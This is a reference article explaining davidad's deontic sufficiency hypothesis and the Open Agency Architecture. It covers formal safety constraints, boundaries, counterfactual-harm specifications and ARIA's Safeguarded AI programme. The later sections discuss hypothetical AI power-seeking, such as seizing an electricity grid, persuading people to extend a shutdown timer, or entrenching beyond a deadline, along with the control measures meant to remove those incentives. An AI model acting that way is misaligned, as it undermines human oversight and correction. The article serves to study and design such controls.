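# The deontic sufficiency hypothesis: ruling out AI catastrophe without specifying human values

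## What does the hypothesis claim, and what is it for?

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is a conjecture in AI safety about how little of human morality an AI system might need to avoid catastrophe. David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The conjecture is roughly that people can write down constraints on the future, in terms they understand, that an AI system could obey and that would make human extinction and comparably permanent losses unlikely. These constraints would leave out most of what people care about. They are called "deontic", which means having to do with duties and prohibitions, because they rule out certain outcomes without specifying which of the remaining ones would be best.

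Dalrymple came to the idea from nearly the opposite direction. By his own account, his work as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began in 2021 with metaethics, in the hope of aligning AI with moral truth if there is such a thing, and then shifted to safety engineering. In his posts of December 2022, he considered how people could best build an AI system that helps to end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could still cause an existential catastrophe by building unsafe AI. The system would have to do this by ethical means and without itself creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. An AI that shared the whole of human values would be one answer, but Dalrymple suspected that there was an easier one.

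### The plan around the hypothesis

The hypothesis is one of four assumptions behind a plan that Dalrymple called the Open Agency Architecture (OAA). AI systems would first help people build a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment changes and how an AI's actions affect it. Other AI systems would help people state, in the model's terms, what must not happen and a few things that should. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would then search inside the model for a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on past observations. A formal checker would try to prove limits on how badly the policy could do. If the proof succeeded and stakeholders approved, the policy would run for a limited time. They could then start again with a better model or better constraints.

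*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, traces the plan's name and many of its high-level ideas to Eric Drexler. Drexler's account, *The Open Agency Model* (2023), appeared two months after Dalrymple's post. It argues for having separate systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, each within a budget and a schedule, rather than giving large tasks to a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. Dalrymple added the demand for proof. He has since marked his 2022 post as largely outdated by the programme he went on to direct at the UK research agency ARIA, but the post remains his full statement of the hypothesis.

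The approach also depends on three other assumptions. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that a purely descriptive world model can be accurate enough about the dynamics that matter while a group of people understands it as fully as people understand existing science. The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that a checker could soon prove high-confidence limits on a policy's behaviour, with powerful AI speeding up the search for a proof but unable to affect its correctness. Deontic sufficiency supplies the property for the checker to prove. The time-bounded optimization thesis is that training can produce capable agents that work to a deadline and do not entrench themselves beyond it.

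### The statement, clause by clause

Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example of a concert. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that the concert will not damage their hearing if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. This limit is easy to understand and follow, and it protects hearing without any theory of what makes music good, though it also allows a bad concert or silence.

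Dalrymple's wording generalises the decibel limit. He conjectures that there is "a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories" with certain properties. A trajectory is one complete course of states and actions over a finite time. Each feature gives every trajectory a score between minus infinity and 0, where 0 means that nothing went wrong in that respect and lower scores mean worse violations. For the concert, the feature could be min(0, 80 − L), where L is the loudest level in decibels. A peak of 70 then scores 0, and a peak of 95 scores −15. Nothing scores above 0, so a very quiet first half cannot make up for a deafening second half.

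The features apply to whole trajectories because, if the score depended only on the final state of the world, the ends could always justify the means. Dalrymple gave this reason the following year in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023).

The conjecture has two parts. First, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if all the features are near 0. Second, some policy can, with high probability, hold the features at 0 using technology within reach of present science.

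Dalrymple does not want the world model to give a single probability for every event, because some uncertainty is Knightian, which means that no single probability expresses it. Kolly and Segerie give the example of market prices, where an analyst can apply a standard pricing model and still have no defensible figure for the chance of a crisis that the model ignores. A credal set represents such uncertainty with many probability distributions. If these put the chance of some disaster anywhere from 1% to 5%, a guarantee has to assume 5%. Credal sets are the core of what Dalrymple calls an infra-Bayesian model. They help with doubts that someone has thought of but cannot quantify, though Kolly and Segerie point out that they do not solve the problem of possibilities that nobody has considered.

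The two halves can now stand as separate formulas. The symbols are this reference's notation, not Dalrymple's. Let F be the set of trajectories on which every feature scores at least −ε, for some small tolerance ε, and let S be the set of trajectories on which existential safety holds. Let Π be the policies that accessible technology could carry out, and let C(π) be the credal set that the world model yields for a policy π. Then, for some small α and β:

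Sufficiency: P(S | F) ≥ 1 − α, for every π in Π and every P in C(π).

Feasibility: P(F) ≥ 1 − β, for at least one π in Π and every P in C(π).

Multiplying the bounds gives P(S) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β) for the policy in the feasibility formula. If α and β are both 1%, the chance of existential safety is at least about 98%.

People write F down in full, so a checker can establish the feasibility formula relative to the world model. Nobody has to write S down, which makes the proposal easier than specifying human values, but without a formal S a checker cannot establish the sufficiency formula. People therefore have to judge for themselves, and be what Dalrymple calls "reasonably confident", that nothing important is missing from F. Their judgement also has to hold for every policy in Π. It would not be enough that F and S have occurred together in ordinary history, because a powerful search may find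 a way of keeping every feature near 0 that nobody had in mind.

Dalrymple expected that if any of his four assumptions were false, this would come to light before deployment, so that the project would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for feasibility, since the search would find no policy that passes. I find it less convincing for sufficiency, because a policy can pass an incomplete list of constraints without any warning. The OAA's safeguard is to tune some AI systems to invent trajectories that satisfy all the current constraints but that people would strongly disapprove of, so that people can add the constraints they forgot. This method catches an omission only if the AI systems find a trajectory that exposes it and people recognise the problem on sight.

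### Why the halves pull against each other

Every new constraint makes F smaller. A well-chosen one raises P(S | F) by removing trajectories that end badly, but no constraint can raise P(F). With no constraints, feasibility is trivial and sufficiency means that the world is safe anyway. A ban on every human death from any cause would do much to achieve sufficiency, but no policy could comply with it. The hypothesis claims that a usable set of constraints exists between these extremes.

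A system cannot achieve existential safety by doing nothing, because existential safety includes safety from AI that other people build, and an idle system leaves that threat in place. In a footnote, Dalrymple makes one concession: for an initial period, while the system is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, the score would count only the difference that its own actions make to the features. This makes the task more feasible at the start, since the system is not immediately scored on harms already under way. It also means that the scoring in this period does not cover everything that could go wrong in the world.

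A wider credal set also makes feasibility harder, because the policy has to pass under more distributions. A commenter on Dalrymple's post thought that much of the plan depended on how wide this set is. It has to include enough models that any harmful policy fails in at least one of them, but not so many that every reasonable policy fails too. The commenter argued that if this balance is possible, it should be possible to show it in a toy example. Dalrymple reportedly agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. The difficulty lies in the world model, so a good set of constraints would not remove it.

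People must also be able to understand the constraints. Dalrymple raised this worry himself in a Q&A below the post, noting that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He hoped that the best formal versions of the relevant concepts would be surprisingly compact. He also pointed to Google's codebase, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines, and to AI assistants, though he warned that reading an assistant's often untruthful output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. The codebase is weaker support than it looks, because code reviewers mostly check whether some lines do their job, while reviewers of safety constraints have to notice what the whole list leaves out.

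### Between human values and bare survival

Dalrymple located the constraints by means of a chain of implications. At one end is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, and which some researchers have proposed as the full target for alignment. At the other end is a very low bar:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

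Q is a property of trajectories, presumably made up of many smaller properties. The left-hand arrow means that any future satisfying everything in CEV also satisfies Q, so Q forbids nothing that CEV requires. The right-hand arrow means that Q rules out killing everyone. Dalrymple places Q strictly inside the "vast moral gulf" between CEV and not killing everyone, so neither implication holds in reverse. He is optimistic that such a Q exists, largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, the separations between living or social systems and their surroundings.

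The chain slightly supports the feasibility half, because if a future that satisfies all of CEV is possible, so is one that satisfies Q, although this doesn't show that present technology can achieve it. The chain doesn't establish sufficiency. A property only slightly stronger than "don't kill everyone" would also sit in the gulf, and it might allow a permanent tyranny, which is an existential catastrophe even with everyone alive. Q therefore has to be much stronger than "don't kill everyone". Dalrymple says Q should limit some of the most important bad things and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to have at least their previous standard of living. He compares this with the growth of law, in which increasingly formal bright lines did much to reduce harm without anyone settling the nature of the good. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a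 model checker applies its specification as written and can't interpret a badly drafted one as a court can.

The slogan that safety and full alignment are independent goals, sometimes used as shorthand for the hypothesis, is a different and vaguer claim. In Dalrymple's chain the two are not independent, because satisfying all of CEV would also deliver Q, but he denies that getting Q requires all of CEV. The slogan could also be true and the hypothesis false, if safety were separable from the rest of human values but had no formulation that people could understand, or if no policy could meet it. The name can also be confusing. In deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, "deontic sufficiency" describes a condition that is enough to reach an ideal situation, as in Li's *Deontic Sufficiency in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, whereas Dalrymple is concerned with what is enough to avoid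 the worst.

### A stopgap by design

Dalrymple wrote in 2022 that he would prefer to find a way to trust AI systems as something like virtuous moral agents, rather than rely on constraints of this kind. He feared that nobody would manage this before someone built artificial general intelligence, so he wanted a parallel plan for a defensive system that needed less insight into ethics. He accepted that this might "route around the central problem", if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He thought something closer to full value learning would be necessary in the long run, because a future run on minimal constraints would waste most of its potential.

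In *A list of core AI safety problems* he wrote that the aim was to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of limited constructive tasks such as supplying clean water. Success would allow more time for work on the harder, CEV-style problem. He added that the absence of a catastrophe is itself hard to specify, mainly because it requires connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI can act. He hoped that AI systems of about human ability could do much of that work.

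The same belief separates Dalrymple from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose proposals for provably beneficial AI otherwise have much in common with the OAA. Russell's approach has machines learn people's values, largely from human behaviour. Dalrymple would rely mainly on conversations with people, grounded in an explicit representation of their preferences. He called his view that success at the current stage "does not require loading very much of human values" a crux. If that view is wrong, the hypothesis loses its motivation, which is to avoid most of the work of specifying human values.

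The hypothesis is much more demanding if the stopgap has to last for decades rather than weeks. The 2022 post allows for a top-level policy that runs for some number of decades. A few months later, Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple as optimistic about constraints that would keep people safe for a few weeks until a better solution arrives, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Similarly, a noise limit that prevents harm over an evening may not prevent it over a working life.

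## What could the constraints be, and how would they be written down?

Dalrymple's Q, the property between full human values and bare survival, must be defined before a checker can test a policy against it. He has offered two main candidates. One is that nobody violates the boundaries around people. The other, an example specification from his work at ARIA, limits counterfactual harm, meaning harm to someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

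### Boundaries as statistical separation

The mathematics of boundaries comes mostly from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, whose examples of a boundary include a cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch speculates that people with different values could agree on respect for boundaries more easily than on most preferences, because such respect can be defined using only information and causation. This is why boundaries appeal to Dalrymple. An AI system could respect them, and so leave a person intact, without a theory of what that person wants.

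The formal tool is the Markov blanket. Let V be the variables inside a system, E the variables outside it and B the variables in between. B is a Markov blanket if

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) × P(E | B).

In other words, for someone who already knows B, learning about the outside adds nothing to what they can infer about the inside.

Critch adds time and direction. He splits B into a passive part P, through which the surroundings act on the system (roughly, perception), and an active part A, through which the system acts on its surroundings. Two quantities then measure leaks, with a prime marking the next time step:

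Infiltration: I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration: I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. If a person's next state of mind depends only on the present one and on what the senses take in, facts about the room add nothing, and infiltration is zero. If an implanted electrode switches a mood on or off according to a fair coin tossed next door, the coin adds one bit about the person's next state that their present state and senses don't provide, so infiltration is 1 bit. Exfiltration is a leak in the other direction, as when a scanner reads thoughts that the person has not expressed. Real systems always leak a little, so Critch requires only that the separation hold approximately.

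Scott Garrabrant's earlier formalism, the Cartesian frame, is a table with an agent's options as rows, the environment's possibilities as columns and the resulting world in each cell. Critch describes his own definition as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided further into a boundary and an interior. Garrabrant would like to define boundaries without presupposing time. Critch's version relies on one clock that ticks in discrete steps for the whole world, and Dalrymple calls this "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with the researcher Chris Lakin. Dalrymple would prefer to order events by which ones can cause which others, and he thinks Garrabrant's more radical approach might be necessary.

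Movement also causes trouble for the Markov blanket definition. Responding to Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, the researcher Abram Demski objected that when a grasshopper jumps, different parts of the world come to lie at its surface, so no fixed set of variables remains its blanket. Demski later stopped endorsing this objection. One commenter replied that the definition requires only statistical independence, not a fixed set of nodes in a diagram, but had no full method for following a blanket as it moves.

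Both of Critch's measures also depend on the probabilities that the model assigns to different histories of the world. In a model where a person never encounters a bullet or a virus, almost any line around that person will look like a good boundary, so the modeller has to include the dangers that the boundary should withstand.

### What counts as a violation

Lakin defines a violation as any infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. This definition is simple but too broad, because people sometimes want things to cross. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each does so by its own decision rule, which describes how its inside and its actions develop from its state and perceptions. He counts the exchange as a crossing but not a violation.

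Dalrymple proposed another definition of piercing a boundary in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. It compares two models of a person. In the restricted model, the surroundings affect the person only through the boundary. The augmented model has the same variables but allows any influence to cross. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the restricted model do worse relative to the augmented one than it would have without the action.

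The difference between the two models' errors equals infiltration, Critch's measure, if both models are the best of their kind and error is the average negative log probability they assign to what happens. The restricted model's error is then the entropy H(V′, A′ | V, A, P), and the augmented model's is H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E). On this reading, an AI system pierces a boundary when it raises infiltration above what it would otherwise have been, so leaks that exist anyway do not count against it.

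Dalrymple applied the definition to cases that a reader had suggested. Distracting someone by speaking probably does not pierce their boundary, but a sound that damages them does. Filling the space around an occupied house with concrete probably pierces the occupant's boundary, because an ordinary model of a person includes being able to walk to the nearby streets. Destroying all of someone's food without touching them almost surely does not, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not. Because of gaps like these, Dalrymple also wanted some positive goals, including food and a breathable atmosphere.

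He was least comfortable with advertising. Familiar kinds of persuasion fit the restricted model, so they do not count as piercing a boundary, but he considered existing advertising "already pretty bad". He suggested either forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all or adding a separate criterion for deception. Such a criterion would require modelling minds as sets of beliefs about the world, which he admitted is not fully accurate.

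Some boundaries also need a human decision before anyone can write them down. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, and how much alcohol one person can serve another before it becomes a violation. Municipal borders and property vary with law and custom. These are moral and political decisions, and the statistics of Markov blankets cannot settle them. Dalrymple's main plan allows for them, because people would help build the world model and would identify which entities in it have boundaries.

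### The night watchman's score

A definition of violation still has to become a score for a whole trajectory. In August 2022, some months before he published the hypothesis, Dalrymple described on Twitter a "night watchman", a single dominant AI system that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing more. The citizens might include AI systems as well as people. In this reference's notation, its score for a trajectory τ is

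N(τ) = minimum over all citizens i of min(bᵢ(τ), rᵢ(τ)).

The term bᵢ is 0 if nobody violates citizen i's boundary, and more negative for worse violations. The term rᵢ is 0 if citizen i has baseline access to natural resources, and negative if not. Suppose Ann scores 0 on both, Bob scores −2 for a resource shortfall, and Cara scores −5 because someone attacked her. The night watchman's score is −5, and improving Ann's or Bob's life can't raise it.

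This matches the form of the hypothesis, since N is near 0 exactly when every bᵢ and rᵢ is near 0. It works less well when N cannot reach 0. If nothing can be done about Cara's −5, a policy could inflict −4 on everyone else without lowering the minimum. It is therefore safer to use the minimum as a threshold than to maximise it. Taking a minimum also requires a common scale, so someone must decide how much hunger is as bad as a given assault.

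Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that such constraints would work for deaths from violence or pandemics, because an attacker or a pathogen has to cross the victim's blanket from outside. They probably would not work for cancer, because a tumour grows inside the blanket and so doesn't lower bᵢ. To remove the tumour, an AI system would itself have to cross the blanket.

A constraint meant only to prevent catastrophe can tolerably leave out cancer, but surgery shows that it could also do harm. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple imagines a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting the skin, and without some formal treatment of consent the patient would have no way to permit it. Critch calls the missing piece "boundary protocols". Dalrymple thought they would be strictly better than his own version if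 they worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. The pandemic case is not entirely clear-cut either. Another of Lakin's readers pointed out that a cell usually lets a virus in through its own gates, and could not say how this differs from taking in nutrients without mentioning what the cell prefers.

The night watchman also doesn't match the definition of piercing. The score falls whenever anyone violates a citizen's boundary, so the night watchman has a reason to stop murders and epidemics. Piercing concerns only what an action adds, so an AI system that lets a murder happen has pierced nothing. A constraint based on the score would require the system to protect people, while one based on piercing would only forbid it from doing damage itself. The counterfactual-harm specification is of the second kind.

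### Counterfactual harm

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives a formula as an example of what a safety specification might look like. With lighter notation, it is

P over ω [ for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 1/10,000.

The symbol ω stands for everything that the world model leaves to chance. The checker compares two runs of the model with the same ω, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. The probability that at least one person suffers harm in the first run but not in the second must stay below 1 in 10,000.

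Suppose an AI system controls a machine that one person uses at a time, and take 1,000 equally likely cases:

| If the AI does nothing | If the AI acts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Injury | 1 |
| Injury | No injury | 4 |
| No injury | Injury | 1 |
| No injury | No injury | 994 |

Without the AI there are 5 injuries. The AI prevents 4 of them and causes 1 new one, so the total falls to 2. The checker rejects the policy because counterfactual harm is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though most people would call the result an improvement. The rule is deontic because prevented injuries can't offset new ones, which is also why it can block policies that would save lives.

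The totals alone don't determine how many new victims there are. If the injury rate falls from 5 to 2 per 1,000, there could be no new victims, because both remaining injuries would have happened anyway, or there could be as many as 2. An experiment that gave the AI to one group and withheld it from another would measure both totals, but nobody can observe the same person in both conditions. The world model therefore has to specify how each person's outcomes with and without the AI are related, and an error there can cause it to miss harm even if it predicts both injury rates perfectly.

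A credal set helps with this because it can hold several models that fit the same data. Suppose the limit on counterfactual harm is 0.1%, and a policy's harm is 0.01% under one model and 0.15% under another. The equal-weight average is 0.08%, which is within the limit, but the policy fails because it must meet the limit under every model in the set. This is the right result if nobody can justify the equal weights, though it means that one overly pessimistic model can rule out a good policy.

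The words "some person" make the formula much stricter for a system that affects many people. If a million people each face an independent risk, the chance that at least one suffers new harm is about a million times the individual risk, so each person's risk would have to stay below 1 in 10 billion. The formula also treats one new injury the same as a million, so a specification aimed at existential safety would need separate, stricter limits for larger harms.

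When Dalrymple revised the thesis as *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he pointed readers to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) for more on measuring harm. Their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), argues that when many people each face some probability of harm, adding up the individual harms weighted by probability is not always appropriate. ARIA's formula avoids the sum by setting a threshold, but it is not their measure. According to Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Beckers and his co-authors compare a person's actual welfare u with the best welfare u* that any alternative could have brought, up to a default level d:

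harm = max(0, min(d, u*) − u).

With a suitable default, this measure counts it as harmful to choose a treatment under which a patient dies when a second treatment would have saved them, even if they would also have died with no treatment. Richens and colleagues object that the measure cannot express the more familiar idea of harm as the number of patients who die but would have lived untreated. ARIA's formula fits their view, since its fixed baseline is doing nothing. Dalrymple's revision also includes regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, among the things a specification language should be able to express, so he had not settled on one baseline.

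The choice matters a great deal for catastrophes. If another developer's AI would kill everyone while this system did nothing, everyone counts as harmed in the baseline, and the formula places no limit on what this system may do to them. A system that does nothing always passes, because its counterfactual harm is zero. A limit on counterfactual harm is therefore easy to satisfy in principle, but it is not sufficient for the hypothesis unless other constraints require the system to protect people.

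The predicate "Harmed" is also still undefined. ARIA plans to define such predicates in the same language as the world model. Boundaries could provide the definition, so that a person counts as harmed if something violates their boundary. The two candidates may therefore work better as parts of one specification than as alternatives.

### Conditions against power-seeking

Even with a good definition of harm, a policy search might find a plan that avoids harm by taking control of everything nearby. *A list of core AI safety problems* adds several conditions meant to remove the incentive to do this. In addition to scoring whole trajectories, it calls for upper and lower limits on the score, or a yes-or-no score for whether a catastrophe occurred. The features in the 2022 hypothesis had no lower limit.

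The next condition is a cap on the required probability. In an uncertain world, an agent can almost always raise its chance of success a little by gaining more power. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 98.5%, and another reaches 99.9% by seizing the electricity grid. A search that maximises probability picks the second. If the score stops rising at 98% (Dalrymple's example), the two plans tie. But the search then gives no extra credit for any plan safer than 98%. For a risk limit as strict as ARIA's 1 in 10,000, the cap would have to be at least 99.99%.

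A cap does not rule out the second plan, which might be easier to find. Dalrymple therefore penalises divergence from the status quo, meaning the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted. When both plans satisfy the cap, the penalty favours the one that changes less. He points out that it also creates a perverse incentive, because the system could reduce the penalty by forcing irrelevant things, including people, to follow their predicted course.

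His remedy is to treat human behaviour as a source of Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the model allows that a woman would go to work tomorrow or would stay at home, and assigns no probability to either. A system that makes her go to work causes no divergence in the first case but a large one in the second, and the penalty depends on the worst case. If the system leaves her alone, she does whatever she would have done, so the divergence is zero in both cases. The best way to keep the penalty low is therefore not to interfere. The argument depends on a suitable measure of divergence, which the list does not define. A reader asked for one, noting that any useful action has side effects that spread through the future.

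The last condition is a shutdown timer. Nothing that happens after the timer expires affects the system's score, so the system gains nothing by persuading people to extend the timer or by building power that would become useful only after the deadline. Kolly and Segerie describe rewards that turn negative if an agent has not shut down in time, with deadlines of perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents under it. After each deadline, people can change course, provided the other constraints have kept most of them physically and mentally intact.

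### How much of this exists

Below the list, a reader objected that the plan relied on unfinished mathematics, such as infra-Bayesianism and boundaries, and doubted that the mathematics would be ready in time or efficient enough at such a scale. Dalrymple replied that this was "basically correct". He called the Open Agency Architecture a research agenda and a story about how its outputs would fit together, not something people already knew how to build, and put its chance of working in time at only about 30%. That estimate covers the whole plan, including the world model and the proofs, so it is not his probability for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

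Work on boundaries continued for a while. Many members of a mathematical research institute attended a Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in April 2024, according to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024). Two months earlier, Dalrymple had listed the need for a better treatment of time and a formal account of consent. Both were research questions for such meetings, and ARIA has not adopted a published solution to either.

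Counterfactual harm has lasted longer than the boundaries of agents as an official example of a specification. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which she wrote as programme director to replace Dalrymple's thesis, still gives the example of an upper bound on harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual, but does not mention boundaries. In May 2026, the programme still aimed to produce a reference definition of the language for writing such specifications.

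## What part has the idea played in guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme?

The 2022 post described one researcher's plan, which led to guaranteed safe AI, a broader research agenda that 17 authors set out in 2024, and to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. Both rely on formal specifications of safety, but neither depends on the full deontic sufficiency hypothesis, and the programme has depended on it even less since late 2025.

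### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The first two, a world model and a safety specification, also appear in the OAA. The specification formally states which trajectories or probabilities of harm are acceptable. The third component is a verifier, which checks an AI system against the specification within the model. The co-authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and they count their own earlier proposals as part of the family.

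Their definition sets three conditions. The specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect of the system relevant to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible.

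None of these conditions requires the specification to be enough for existential safety. One of the paper's examples is a program that translates code from one language to another without changing what the code does. A researcher can therefore support guaranteed safe AI and doubt the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes necessary when people want such a guarantee for an AI system that could itself cause an existential catastrophe, or that is meant to prevent one. The third condition also makes omissions more serious, because if people leave a danger out of the specification, the definition doesn't require them to model it either.

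### How much a specification has to contain

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on eight levels by how much safety each would bring if it worked. The last column's comparison with the hypothesis is not theirs.

| Level | Specification | Does existential safety at this level depend on the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | No |
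| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | No, because there are no formal constraints |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Yes, in a very strong form: a few simple rules would have to be enough |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | On a weaker version, because people understand only part of the specification |
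| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems write and people audit in full | Yes |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Yes |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | No, this is the task that the hypothesis is meant to avoid |

The OAA is closest to Level 5, because AI systems would help people write constraints and people would then review them. On this scale, the hypothesis is that Level 5 or 6 would be enough for survival.

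The paper contains an argument against this bet. "Harm" is hard to define, so engineers tend to replace it with something easier to measure. The substitute may match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but diverge from them when a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimisation, whereas the hypothesis depends on a fairly coarse one being enough.

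One possible answer is that an inaccurate constraint is acceptable if it errs on the safe side. An 80-decibel limit is a poor measure of hearing damage because it forbids many harmless concerts, but a promoter can't exploit that error to deafen anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. But one of their examples requires that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. Such a system could hardly protect people from another developer's AI, so this condition would not satisfy the hypothesis.

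The authors also acknowledge other difficulties. If a specification forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice, the verifier needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove these problems, because even unlimited data usually fits many different accounts of what people want, and the learned result is typically hard to interpret.

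Partly for these reasons, the definition allows several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Requiring a system to satisfy every candidate specification produces one longer list of constraints, and people still have to judge whether that list is sufficient. A distribution is more permissive. Suppose the limit on the average probability of a violation is 2%, and one reading of "harm" has a weight of 1%. A policy that is certain to violate that reading, but never violates the others, has an average of 1% and passes. Neither method helps with a danger that every candidate leaves out.

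Dalrymple and colleagues write that Bengio's approach also avoids committing to a single theory of the world, by training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. They cite the same work as one way to learn safety specifications, so a guaranteed safe system need not start with a fixed list of human-written constraints.

### Electricity grids as a test case

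ARIA's programme began with a more modest task than existential safety. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set out to challenge the view that no formal specification can capture real-world safety. The programme would build a tool that let experts in fields such as power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. It would then demonstrate a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act only within verified limits. The demonstration would cover at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or optimising clinical trials.

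Dalrymple also planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists. They would develop ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, agree on specifications and decide whether to deploy a system. He worried that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications would also work for specifications that ignored some of the people affected.

Success with a grid would support part of the hypothesis by showing that people can write constraints on a real system in terms they understand, and that a capable policy can satisfy them. It would be much weaker evidence that such constraints are enough to prevent catastrophe, partly because of how Dalrymple chose the test cases. He wanted fields that scientists already understood in principle and could measure in detail, that were not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and that had an existing method of control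 for comparison. Preventing existential catastrophe meets few of these criteria. Grid engineers can check a list of constraints against past blackouts to see what it omits, but this is impossible for human extinction because it has never happened.

The thesis also focused on harm arising within the controlled system. Work on a grid would therefore not address protection from AI that other people build, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem. Failure would have been more informative than success, because if experts could not specify safety for a grid, it would be hard to believe that anyone could specify it for the world.

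Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would persuade governments and companies that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical. They might then agree to use frontier AI only in such systems until the systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. In his simple game-theoretic model, this agreement became attractive if reaching that point took less than about 15 years and the systems captured more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Only the final step, defending humanity, would require constraints sufficient for existential safety.

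### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications for its main award closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities a specialised team would have developed to arrive by default. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. His leading idea for a new demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

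ARIA then cancelled the second round of its cyber-physical applications, which included electricity grids, but let first-round projects finish. According to ARIA's programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer interface offers less protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without it.

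ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director, and presents the change as a normal result of fixed-term appointments. Ammann had helped shape the programme from the start and is one of the guaranteed safe AI paper's 17 authors. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser.

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning to the mathematical tools. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity, then move to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The thesis does not mention the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

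A specification for a firewall belongs at about Level 3 and can be valuable even if no list of constraints could ensure human survival, so the programme no longer depends on the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also more demanding now that hope for an agreement has been lost. If developers don't have to use gatekeepers, verified constraints apply only to AI systems whose developers choose them. Those systems would then have to protect people from the unconstrained ones, as well as avoid doing harm themselves.

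### Where people still have to trust

The programme faces a small version of the hypothesis's sufficiency problem, which is whether meeting a specification is enough to ensure safety. Ammann observes that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

An AI system can try any number of strategies to find a proof, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the result. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can consist of only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can inspect this code, so they don't need to trust the AI or understand the proof. However, the checker can't establish whether the proven statement is the one people needed.

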